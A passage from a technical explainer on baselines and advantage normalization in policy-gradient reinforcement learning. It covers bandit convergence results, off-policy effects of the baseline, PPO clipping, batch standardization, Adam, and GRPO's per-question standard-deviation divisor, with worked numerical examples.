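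They also proved that such a run can stay on the worse arm forever. For example, suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5. If the policy keeps drawing the worse arm, the probabilities of those draws are 0.50, 0.73, 0.84, 0.91 and so on. They approach 1 so fast that their infinite product is about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of all runs would never try the better arm. The average of $\theta$ over all runs still rises by $\eta$ per step, because the rare draws of the better arm at a small $p$ produce very large increases in $\theta$.

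In this problem, any constant baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure, since both possible updates then make the better arm more likely. For a baseline of $b^* + \epsilon$, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy can fail when $\epsilon < -1$ and that it converges to the better arm when $\epsilon$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1. For $\epsilon \geq 1$, they proved only that $\theta$ eventually exceeds any given threshold, though it may fall back below it.

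With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ can let the policy settle on a suboptimal arm. If the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0 and the policy starts with equal probabilities, $b^*$ is about 0.57, so drawing the 0.7 arm gives a positive advantage and makes that arm more likely. If the policy keeps drawing it, $b^*$ falls towards 0.5, because the rarely chosen arms have the largest scores and dominate the weighted average. The advantage of the 0.7 arm therefore grows from 0.13 towards 0.2, and with positive probability the policy never draws another arm. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance, but the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 because every draw raises that arm's probability. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best arms, so this result is more useful as a counterexample to minimizing variance than as a practical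 recipe.

### Ordinary policy gradient

The ordinary gradient for the two-armed problem is the natural gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor slows learning as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. At $b = -1$ and $p = 0.01$, drawing the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by $0.01\eta$, compared with $1.01\eta$ under the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, ordinary policy gradient converges to the better of two arms for any bounded baseline.

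Later theorems cover the update with no baseline for more arms and constant step sizes. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that this update converges to the best arm when the constant step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant step size, assuming that no two arms have the same average reward. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, showed that if the step size $\eta$ is small relative to the gap between the best and second-best arms, the total reward lost over $n$ rounds with $k$ arms is at most of order $k \log(n) \log(k)/\eta$.

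An algorithm that eventually converges can still take impractically long. In a four-armed simulation in *Small steps no more*, all ten runs converged at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, however, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. The baseline also matters over a finite run. When Chung and colleagues repeated the three-armed experiment with ordinary gradients and equal starting probabilities, some of the 40 runs with the low baseline did not find the best arm in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines did.

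Chung and colleagues had mixed results beyond bandits. They tested a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 nearby and one worth 1 in the furthest room. Under natural policy gradient with low baselines, the policy lost its randomness early, and at $\epsilon = -1$ the agent ended up reaching no goal. Higher baselines led to more reward, though the policy did not fully converge to the best route. With ordinary gradients, shifting the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When they scaled the shift to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline again preserved more randomness but led to less reward. A high baseline therefore does not reliably improve learning outside the problems they analysed.

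### How the value function prevents early commitment

In the three-armed experiment, the value function avoided the trap that caught the minimum-variance baseline. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why with a quantity called the committal rate. Imagine that a learner draws the same arm $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be that arm's probability after $t$ steps. The committal rate is

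$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{c \ge 0 : \limsup_{t \to \infty}\, t^{c}\,\big[1 - \pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}.$$

Roughly, the probability of choosing anything else shrinks like $t^{-\kappa}$. A larger rate means a more aggressive update.

The critical rate is 1, meaning that the chance of trying another arm falls as $1/t$. If the chance at step $t$ is $1/t^2$, the probability of never trying another arm from step 2 onwards is $\tfrac12$. If the chance is $1/t$, the probability of not having done so between step 2 and step $n$ is $1/n$, which goes to zero. A learner whose chance of trying another arm falls no faster than $1/t$ is certain to leave a bad arm eventually, but a faster decline can keep it there forever.

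Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when all rewards are positive. Each draw raises the arm's parameter by at least a fixed amount, so the other probabilities shrink exponentially. Subtracting the value function $V$ reduces the rate to 1, because the advantage of a dominant arm fades as its probability grows:

$$r(a) - V = \sum_{a' \neq a} \pi(a')\,\big(r(a) - r(a')\big) \le 1 - \pi(a)$$

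for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the three-armed policy puts 99% on the 0.7 arm and splits the rest equally. The value function is then 0.698 and the arm's advantage is 0.002. The minimum-variance baseline is about 0.50, and the advantage is 0.20, a hundred times as large. With the value function as baseline, the policy eventually draws the best arm, whose tiny probability makes the natural update large. The value then rises above 0.7, and further draws of the 0.7 arm make that arm less likely.

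Mei, Chung and colleagues proved that with the value baseline, a policy trained by natural gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1, and its expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. They extended the result to tasks with several states. Lower variance does not explain the result, because the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline.

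Their theorem requires the true value function as the baseline, which Mei, Zhong and colleagues later called "unrealistic". When rewards are noisy, the step size must also depend on the sampled arm's true average reward, and the policy can be slow to recover from a bad start. In a simulation with 20 arms, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an arm with an average reward of 0.95 and took about eight million steps to move to one with an average reward of 0.97.

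### Reusing samples from an older policy

Another way to avoid early commitment, proposed by Chung and colleagues, is to draw actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every arm and weight each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Natural policy gradient then converges for any bounded baseline, provided the smallest sampling probability does not fall too fast. These importance weights are hard to use for long responses because the weight of a whole response is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*).

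Without the weights, a baseline changes the average update itself. Let $\mu$ be the older policy that produced the responses and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big].$$

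The last average is zero only while the two policies agree. In general it equals $-\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, because $\theta$ enters that divergence only through $-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log \pi_\theta]$. The baseline $b$ therefore contributes $+\,b\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so raising $b$ pushes the policy away from the older one and lowering it pulls the policy back. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives the same decomposition for a lowered group mean and describes the extra term as imitation of an older version of the model.

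Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this unweighted update leads. For a softmax policy with one parameter per response, the average gradient for response $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - b\big) - \big(V^\mu - b\big)\,\pi_\theta(y),$$

where $V^\mu$ is the older policy's average reward. Only the second term depends on the current policy. When $b < V^\mu$, it acts as a brake that grows with the probability of $y$. At $b = V^\mu$ the brake vanishes, so every parameter keeps moving at a constant speed, and all the probability ends up on the response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$, barring ties. Above $V^\mu$ the brake becomes an accelerator.

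For example, suppose the arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the older policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. Its average reward is 0.59. Training to the limit on its samples gives the following policies.

| Baseline | Arm paying 1 | Arm paying 0.7 | Arm paying 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.6% | 74.8% | 12.6% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0% | 0.75 |
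| 0.4 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 0.59 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

The average reward rises in every row, but the last policy can no longer improve because it never samples the best arm. In this example, the best arm already disappears at a baseline of 0.5, well below the average reward. A very low baseline avoids this but slows learning. If each new policy supplies the samples for the next round, the odds of the best arm over the second, once only those two remain, grow per round by a factor of 2 at $b = 0.4$, 1.43 at $b = 0$, and only 1.03 at $b = -10$.

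Arnal and colleagues proved that any baseline below $V^\mu$ gives a policy at least as good as the older one, and that repeated rounds reach the best reward only if the baseline lies below some threshold. Their simulation with 100 arms was consistent with these results. The final policy kept many arms when the baseline was below the average reward of 0.54, but only one once the baseline reached that average. After 40 rounds, baselines just below the average also gave lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

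The usual group-mean baseline estimates $V^\mu$, so it sits exactly at the critical point. Arnal and colleagues tested small shifts from this baseline by training language models on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They sampled eight responses per question, scored them 1 or $-1$, and refreshed the sampling policy only every 250 steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, all seven runs using the group mean collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 were more stable. Runs with baselines above the mean collapsed sooner. Among runs with baselines below the mean, training accuracy tended to be higher when the baseline was closer to the mean.

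Training with the lowered baseline was also faster than with GRPO and reached higher test accuracy in these runs, though Arnal and colleagues cautioned that firm conclusions would need more tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later reported more mixed results. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, and scored 79.2% on MATH-500, compared with 70.2%. But it did worse than GRPO on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, including AIME 2025, where it scored 14.2% compared with 18.5%.

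A KL penalty can make the group mean safe again with older samples. Cao and colleagues proved that an update using such samples leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it uses either importance weights for whole responses or a KL penalty inside the reward with one particular baseline. Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy then answers correctly 73.1% of the time. Subtracting $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward gives both answers an adjusted reward of 0.62. The group mean is therefore 0.62 whichever policy supplied the samples, and subtracting it makes every advantage zero. With a baseline of 0.5, both advantages would be 0.12, and samples from a policy that is right half the time would pull the optimal policy towards that policy. The result applies to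 a penalty inside the reward, as in PPO, but not to the separate loss term that GRPO uses.

Cao and colleagues also connect a lowered baseline to pessimism, the practice in offline reinforcement learning of distrusting actions that the data barely cover. With the lower baseline, their performance guarantee holds if the samples cover one good comparison policy well, whereas without it the samples must cover every policy the model could represent.

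### How the baseline interacts with clipping

PPO weights samples by probability ratios, but because it clips them, the baseline can still change the average update. A sample with a positive advantage drops out of the gradient when its ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$, and one with a negative advantage drops out when its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Changing the baseline can flip the sign of an advantage, which can change which samples drop out.

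The earlier choice between rewards of 11 and 10 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the samples come from a policy that picked each action half the time, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the probability of the better action has since risen to 0.65, the ratios are 1.3 for that action and 0.7 for the other. If it has fallen to 0.35, the ratios are reversed. Without clipping, the average update is 0.23 in both cases for every baseline. Clipping changes this average as follows.

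| Baseline | Average update at 0.65 | Average update at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.28 | 2.50 |
| 10.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 20 | −2.05 | 2.28 |

With a baseline of 10.5, clipping works as intended: it stops the policy from moving further in the good direction but still lets the update correct a bad move. With a baseline of 0, both advantages are positive. At 0.65, clipping drops the better action from the update because its ratio is too high, but keeps the worse one, so the update strongly favours the worse action. A baseline of 20 has a similar effect, because clipping drops the worse action and the update pushes down the better one. A badly centred baseline therefore makes clipping pull the policy strongly back towards the old one.

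*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related balance in language-model training, in which advantages that sum to zero within a group, together with the ratio limits, keep the positive and negative parts of the loss at comparable sizes. Shifting the group mean means the advantages no longer sum to zero, even before any token reaches a limit.

With a right-or-wrong checker, moving the baseline between 0 and 1 changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs, so each response keeps the same clipping limit. With partial credit, moving the baseline can also change the sign. A program that passes half its tests has an advantage of $+0.1$ with a baseline of 0.4 and $-0.1$ with a baseline of 0.6. If a token in that program has reached a ratio of 1.3, it contributes nothing to the update when the baseline is 0.4, but training lowers its probability when the baseline is 0.6.

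## Standardizing advantages across a whole batch

Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages just before the update. They subtract the batch mean $\mu_A$ and divide by the batch standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

In practice they also add a tiny constant to $\sigma_A$ to avoid dividing by zero.

If $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ were fixed numbers, standardization would not change the direction of the average update. The mean would act as a constant baseline, and dividing by $\sigma_A$ would scale every sample's contribution equally, as changing the learning rate does. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that batch standardization preserves convergence guarantees, whereas a divisor that varies from question to question does not. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets the division as an adaptive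 step size. In its experiments with simulated robots, $\sigma_A$ fell quickly and then levelled off on some tasks, which lengthened the steps, and rose slowly on others, which shortened them.

### Two questions with a shared mean

Suppose half the responses in a large batch answer a question with a success rate of 0.9, and the other half answer one with a success rate of 0.1, so the batch mean is 0.5. If each question has its own parameter, as in the one-parameter policy, the true gradient is 0.09 for both questions.

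| Baseline | Advantages at $p = 0.9$ (right, wrong) | Advantages at $p = 0.1$ (right, wrong) | Average gradient for each question | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Each question's own mean | +0.1, −0.9 | +0.9, −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both baselines give the correct average. Dividing by the batch standard deviation of 0.5 then doubles every advantage in the first row, and the average gradient becomes 0.18 for both questions.

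The extra 0.16 in the mean squared advantage is the variance of the success rates across questions. With the batch mean as baseline, a right answer to the easy question earns a large positive advantage even though the policy nearly always gets it right. In a group of four such responses, all four are right 66% of the time, and the update raises the probability of all of them without any evidence that one is better than another. These effects cancel on average but add noise. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, the noise is roughly proportional to the mean squared advantage, so using the batch mean takes about 2.8 times as many responses to reach the same precision.

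The one-parameter policy is an exception. Its minimum-variance baseline is $1-p$, and at both success rates the batch mean, 0.5, is closer to that than the question's own mean, $p$. A single gradient estimate therefore has a standard deviation of 0.12 with the batch mean as the baseline and 0.24 with the question's own mean.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) raise a different objection in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They say subtracting the mean hampers exploration because it can make a small positive advantage negative. If the batch mean is 0.1, an advantage of 0.05 becomes −0.05. However, subtracting the mean leaves the average gradient unchanged for on-policy samples, and a higher baseline preserved exploration in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues. The objection is stronger when clipping is active, because the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies.

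### Statistical bias in a finite batch

In practice, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ depend on the sampled responses, including the one whose advantage they standardize. This dependence in the mean only makes the average update slightly smaller, as with GRPO's group mean. The standard deviation is a bigger problem because the advantage is divided by a quantity that varies with the response's own reward.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, analyse rewards that consist of a common mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise in response $i$ is $e_i$, the expected square of the standard deviation $D$ of $N$ samples is

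$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid e_i] = \frac{N-1}{N^2}\Big[(N-1)\,\sigma^2 + e_i^2\Big].$$

An unusual reward increases its own divisor, which shrinks its advantage. With four samples, the square root of this expression is twice as large for a reward three standard deviations from the mean as for one at the mean. With 1,024 samples, it is only 0.4% larger.

This dependence can change the direction of the average update. Suppose a batch has four questions with one response each, and the success rate is 0.9 for one question and 0.1 for the other three. All four true gradients are 0.09. After standardization, the average update is 0.152 for the easy question and 0.143 for each hard one, so the easy question gets about 6% more weight. This happens because the three hard questions usually all produce wrong answers, and a batch with one right answer has a smaller standard deviation (0.43) than a batch with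 two (0.5). In a batch of 1,024 responses with the same mix of questions, the difference in weight is below 0.1%.

Many implementations compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each minibatch, the part of the batch used for one update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that these statistics are noisy when minibatches are small. For Gaussian advantages, the typical error in $\sigma_A$ is about 9% with 64 samples and 2% with 1,024.

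### Batches with nearly equal rewards

Suppose a policy has almost solved its task. The true advantages are close to zero, and most of the variation in the estimates comes from the critic's errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by $\sigma_A$ multiplies those errors by about 100. The batch then changes the parameters about as much as one with real differences between actions, although it contains little information about which actions are better.

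Right-or-wrong rewards can also produce extreme values. If 1,023 of 1,024 responses are marked correct, the remaining one has an advantage of about −1 before dividing by the standard deviation and −32 after. If the checker marked that response wrong by mistake, the update strongly discourages a correct answer.

Qi and colleagues tested standardization in PPO-style training with a critic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should come close to a perfect reward. Training rewards were similar with and without standardization. With standardization, the range of the advantages widened during training, and the model did worse on AIME 2025, a held-out test. In a later experiment with about 40,300 problems, removing standardization helped only modestly. They suggest that training there had not fully converged, but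 they still recommend leaving the advantages unscaled.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, put a floor under the divisor. Their system, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on imagined outcomes. They used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, whose rewards differ greatly in size and frequency. The objective includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, so the scale of the rewards determines how much the policy explores. DreamerV3 divides the advantages by

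$$\max(1, S),$$

where $S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed so that each new batch contributes only 1%. If returns span a range of 200, DreamerV3 divides by 200. If they span 0.01, it leaves the advantages alone. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme episodes from setting the scale, and smoothing makes the divisor nearly independent of any one response.

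Hafner and colleagues chose DreamerV3's rule over standardizing the advantages because standardization puts the same total weight on rewards even when the agent can't reach any. It then amplifies noise, which can outweigh the exploration bonus. If the only reward comes from a right-or-wrong checker, returns span at most 1, so DreamerV3's rule would never rescale them.

Some language-model methods use the batch standard deviation because it is less likely to be close to zero than the standard deviation of a single group. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes RLOO++, which standardizes leave-one-out advantages over the batch and then rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. But groups whose responses all receive the same reward still lower the divisor. If 80% of the groups are unanimous in this way and the rest have a success rate of 0.5, $\sigma_A$ in a batch with large groups is about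 0.22 instead of 0.5. Dividing by it makes the remaining advantages 2.2 times as large as they would be in a batch without unanimous groups.

### What Adam cancels

The effect of rescaling also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The standard choice for training with GRPO is AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and takes a step of

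$$\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \delta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ a small constant. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 10, so the step barely changes. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if $\delta$ is negligible and the loss contains no separate penalty.

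A KL penalty in the loss breaks this invariance. If $\sigma_A$ is 0.25, dividing by it makes the reward part of the gradient four times as large and leaves the penalty part unchanged. With Adam, this has the same effect as cutting the penalty coefficient to a quarter of its value.

The constant $\delta$ can also matter. Fontana and colleagues note that it defaults to $10^{-8}$ in the PyTorch library, but that some reinforcement-learning code sets it to $10^{-5}$, and papers often don't report it. For a parameter with $\sqrt{v} = 10^{-5}$, the larger value halves the step. Making the advantages ten times as large would restore the step to 91% of its full size.

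Adam also cannot cancel a scale that changes quickly, because with the usual settings $v$ averages over roughly 1,000 updates. Suppose one batch has $\sigma_A = 0.5$ and the next has 0.05. Without standardization, the second batch's gradient is about a tenth as large, other things being equal, and Adam divides both gradients by nearly the same amount. With standardization, the two batches have about equal weight. Under Adam, batch standardization therefore mostly changes the relative weight of different batches.

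If the gradients shrink slowly over thousands of updates, Adam enlarges the steps again, even when the advantages are unscaled. This complicates Qi and colleagues' argument that updates should fade as the policy approaches an optimum.

Adam can also weaken PPO's clipping, whatever the scale of the advantages. Fontana and colleagues proved that Adam keeps moving the parameters after clipping has reduced the gradient to zero, because $m$ still contains earlier gradients. If $m$ keeps 90% of its value at each update, a common setting, five further updates move the parameters about 3.7 full steps past the point where clipping should have stopped them.

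### Ablations on simulated robots

Before language-model training became common, researchers tested standardization mainly on simulated robots. The largest of these studies, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot-control tasks to compare over 50 implementation choices. It sampled combinations of normalization settings and learning rates at random, then compared the 95th percentile of performance for each setting.

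Standardizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference, but normalizing the policy's inputs was crucial on four of the five tasks. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on a third.

One would expect this result for advantages because Adam is insensitive to scale. Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam with no KL penalty or exploration bonus in these runs, and varying the learning rate could compensate for much of any remaining difference in step size. The result therefore provides little evidence about training with a separate penalty.

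Smaller studies found larger effects in both directions. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, standardization improved PPO on some robot tasks and worsened it on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) reports that standardization worsened the performance of agents learning to navigate to a given point. The paper considers division by a very small standard deviation early in training and noisy minibatch statistics later as possible causes. Modified standardization outperformed ordinary minibatch standardization with one of two network designs, but the difference was not statistically significant with the other.

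### REINFORCE++

Hu and colleagues designed REINFORCE++ to standardize advantages over the whole batch, so it needs neither a critic nor GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. The basic version can work with a single response per prompt. This version subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and standardizes the result over the batch, so the batch mean is its only baseline.

A variant called REINFORCE++-Baseline samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then standardizes over the batch. Each group's advantages already sum to zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing. Each response therefore gets its leave-one-out advantage multiplied by a factor shared across the batch. For the two questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, that factor approaches $1/0.3$ in large groups. A correct answer to the hard question then gets an advantage of $+3$,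 and the average gradient is 0.3 for both questions.

Hu and colleagues recommend the basic version for general tasks with diverse prompts, and the variant for complex tasks such as multi-step tool use, where many responses carry no useful information. They also report that the basic version works best with rewards of 1 and −1, while the variant works equally well with 1 and 0. The KL penalty inside the reward may explain this difference, because using 1 and −1 doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which halves the penalty's relative weight. Standardization alone cannot explain it, because it gives the same advantages for both reward schemes.

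In their experiments, the basic version, using one response per prompt, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, and GRPO, using four, scored 46.8. On five sets of competition problems that the model attempted with Python tools, REINFORCE++-Baseline averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The methods also differed in group size, KL penalty or use of a critic, so these results do not isolate the effect of the divisor.

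In Hu and colleagues' Gaussian model, the standardized advantage converges to the true advantage divided by $\sigma$ as the batch grows. Their proof counts an estimate as unbiased only if its average equals the true advantage, so by that definition the standardized advantage remains biased unless $\sigma = 1$. They call it "effectively unbiased", arguing that its bias vanishes as the batch grows, but only the divisor's dependence on individual responses vanishes. In a very large batch, the average update points along the true gradient and has $1/\sigma$ times its length.

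The difference in length matters for REINFORCE++-Baseline because its KL penalty is a separate loss term, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward as $\sigma_A$ falls.

With a large sample, a batch-wide divisor preserves the gradient's direction because it is the same for every question. Each group's standard deviation also converges to a constant as the number of responses per question grows, but that constant depends on the question. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the group standard deviations approach 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing by them increases the harder question's weight relative to the easier one by a factor of 1.67, however many responses the policy samples.

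## Dividing by each question's own standard deviation

GRPO uses a separate divisor for each question. If $R_1, \dots, R_G$ are the rewards of the $G$ responses to one question and $\bar R$ is their mean, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because their rewards have the smallest standard deviations. Liu and colleagues described this "question-level difficulty bias" in March 2025. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division and uses $R_i - \bar R$ as the advantage.

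### The update from one group

Suppose a checker marks $k$ of the $G$ responses correct and the rest wrong, with at least one of each. The mean reward is $k/G$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{G}\Big)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

All correct responses share one advantage and all wrong responses share another:

$$\hat A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

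Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the mean score of the wrong ones. The group's update is the average of advantage times score, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i s_i = \frac{k \hat A_+}{G}\,\bar s_+ + \frac{(G-k)\hat A_-}{G}\,\bar s_- = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick prove this identity for any group size and any number of parameters. The identity applies to the first update after sampling, without the KL penalty or the division by response length. Removing the division by $\sigma$ multiplies the result by another $\sigma$, giving $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$.

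For a single group, then, GRPO and the undivided rule move the parameters in the same direction, away from the wrong responses and towards the correct ones, but by different distances. Over a batch of many questions, these differences change the direction of the total update.

With eight responses per question, the numbers are as follows.

| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response | Update factor with division ($\sigma$) | Update factor without division ($\sigma^2$) |
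|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives questions at the extremes more relative weight, but the evenly split group has the largest update factor with or without the division. The division triples the factor for a group with one correct response and doubles it for an even split, so the lopsided group's factor rises from 44% of the even split's to 66%. "Difficulty bias" therefore does not mean that GRPO learns most from extreme questions. A lone correct response does get a larger advantage than a correct response in an even split (2.65 against 1, in the first and third rows), but that advantage applies to only one response out of eight.

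The length of the update is the factor times the length of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, so Bay and Yearick are not quite right to describe the factor itself as the length. The contrast has length 1 for the one-parameter policy from earlier sections, but in a large model its length varies between questions, and much of it may be noise. Suppose for illustration that each response's score were pure noise with variance $v$, unrelated to the reward. The variance of the group's update would then be $\frac{v}{G^2}\sum_i \hat A_i^2$. Standardized advantages always have a mean square of 1, so this is $v/G$ for every group that contains both right and wrong answers. Under GRPO, a group with one correct response therefore adds as much noise as an evenly split group. Under the undivided rule, the variance is $v\sigma^2/G$, and the group with one correct response adds only 44% as much noise as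 the evenly split one.

### How much weight moves on a real set of questions

The size of the shift depends on how many questions have success rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, the published data include the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%.

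Bay and Yearick added up the update factors over the whole collection, using the large-group values $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it.

| Success rate | Share of the total without division | Share of the total with division |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

Dividing by the standard deviation thus nearly doubles the share of the extreme questions. With groups of eight the shift is smaller, because many groups from extreme questions contain only right or only wrong answers. These are shares of the update factors, so they equal shares of the actual update only if the contrast between right and wrong responses has about the same length for every question. They also describe one fixed model, and they change as the policy improves and more questions move into the easy extreme.

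### The objective each divisor implies

The update factor says how hard a group pushes. To see what the pushing achieves on average, one needs the average contrast. The gradient of the success rate comes only from the correct responses, so

$$\nabla_\theta p = \sum_{o\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = p\;\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{correct}].$$

The average score over all responses is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{wrong}] = -\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. The average contrast is the average score of correct responses minus that of wrong responses, which equals $\nabla_\theta p / \big(p(1-p)\big)$.

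In a large group, $k/G$ is close to $p$ and $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. The undivided rule multiplies the contrast by $p(1-p)$, which leaves $\nabla_\theta p$, the true gradient of the success rate. GRPO multiplies it by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

On average, then, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result. By the same reasoning, dividing by any $c(p)$ implies an objective $h$ whose derivative is $1/c(p)$. That derivative is the difficulty weight, the factor by which the rule multiplies the gradient of a question's success rate.

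| Divisor | Implied objective | Difficulty weight at $p = 0.05$ | at $p = 0.5$ | at $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Mean | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ (log-odds) | 21.05 | 4 | 21.05 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since scaling a whole row is equivalent to changing the learning rate. A question with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, 10 times as much when the divisor is the mean, and 5.3 times as much when it is the variance.

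These weights are consistent with the update factors in the earlier table because the two multiply different quantities. The weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$, which is often small when the success rate is near 0 or 1, while the factor multiplies the contrast, which need not shrink there. For the one-parameter policy, $\nabla_\theta p$ is 0.0475 at a success rate of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Multiplying by the weights, 4.59 and 2, gives average updates of 0.22 and 0.5, so the parameter again moves furthest at 50%. Dividing by the variance instead would make both average updates 1. Because $\theta$ is this policy's log-odds, the log-odds would then rise at a constant rate.

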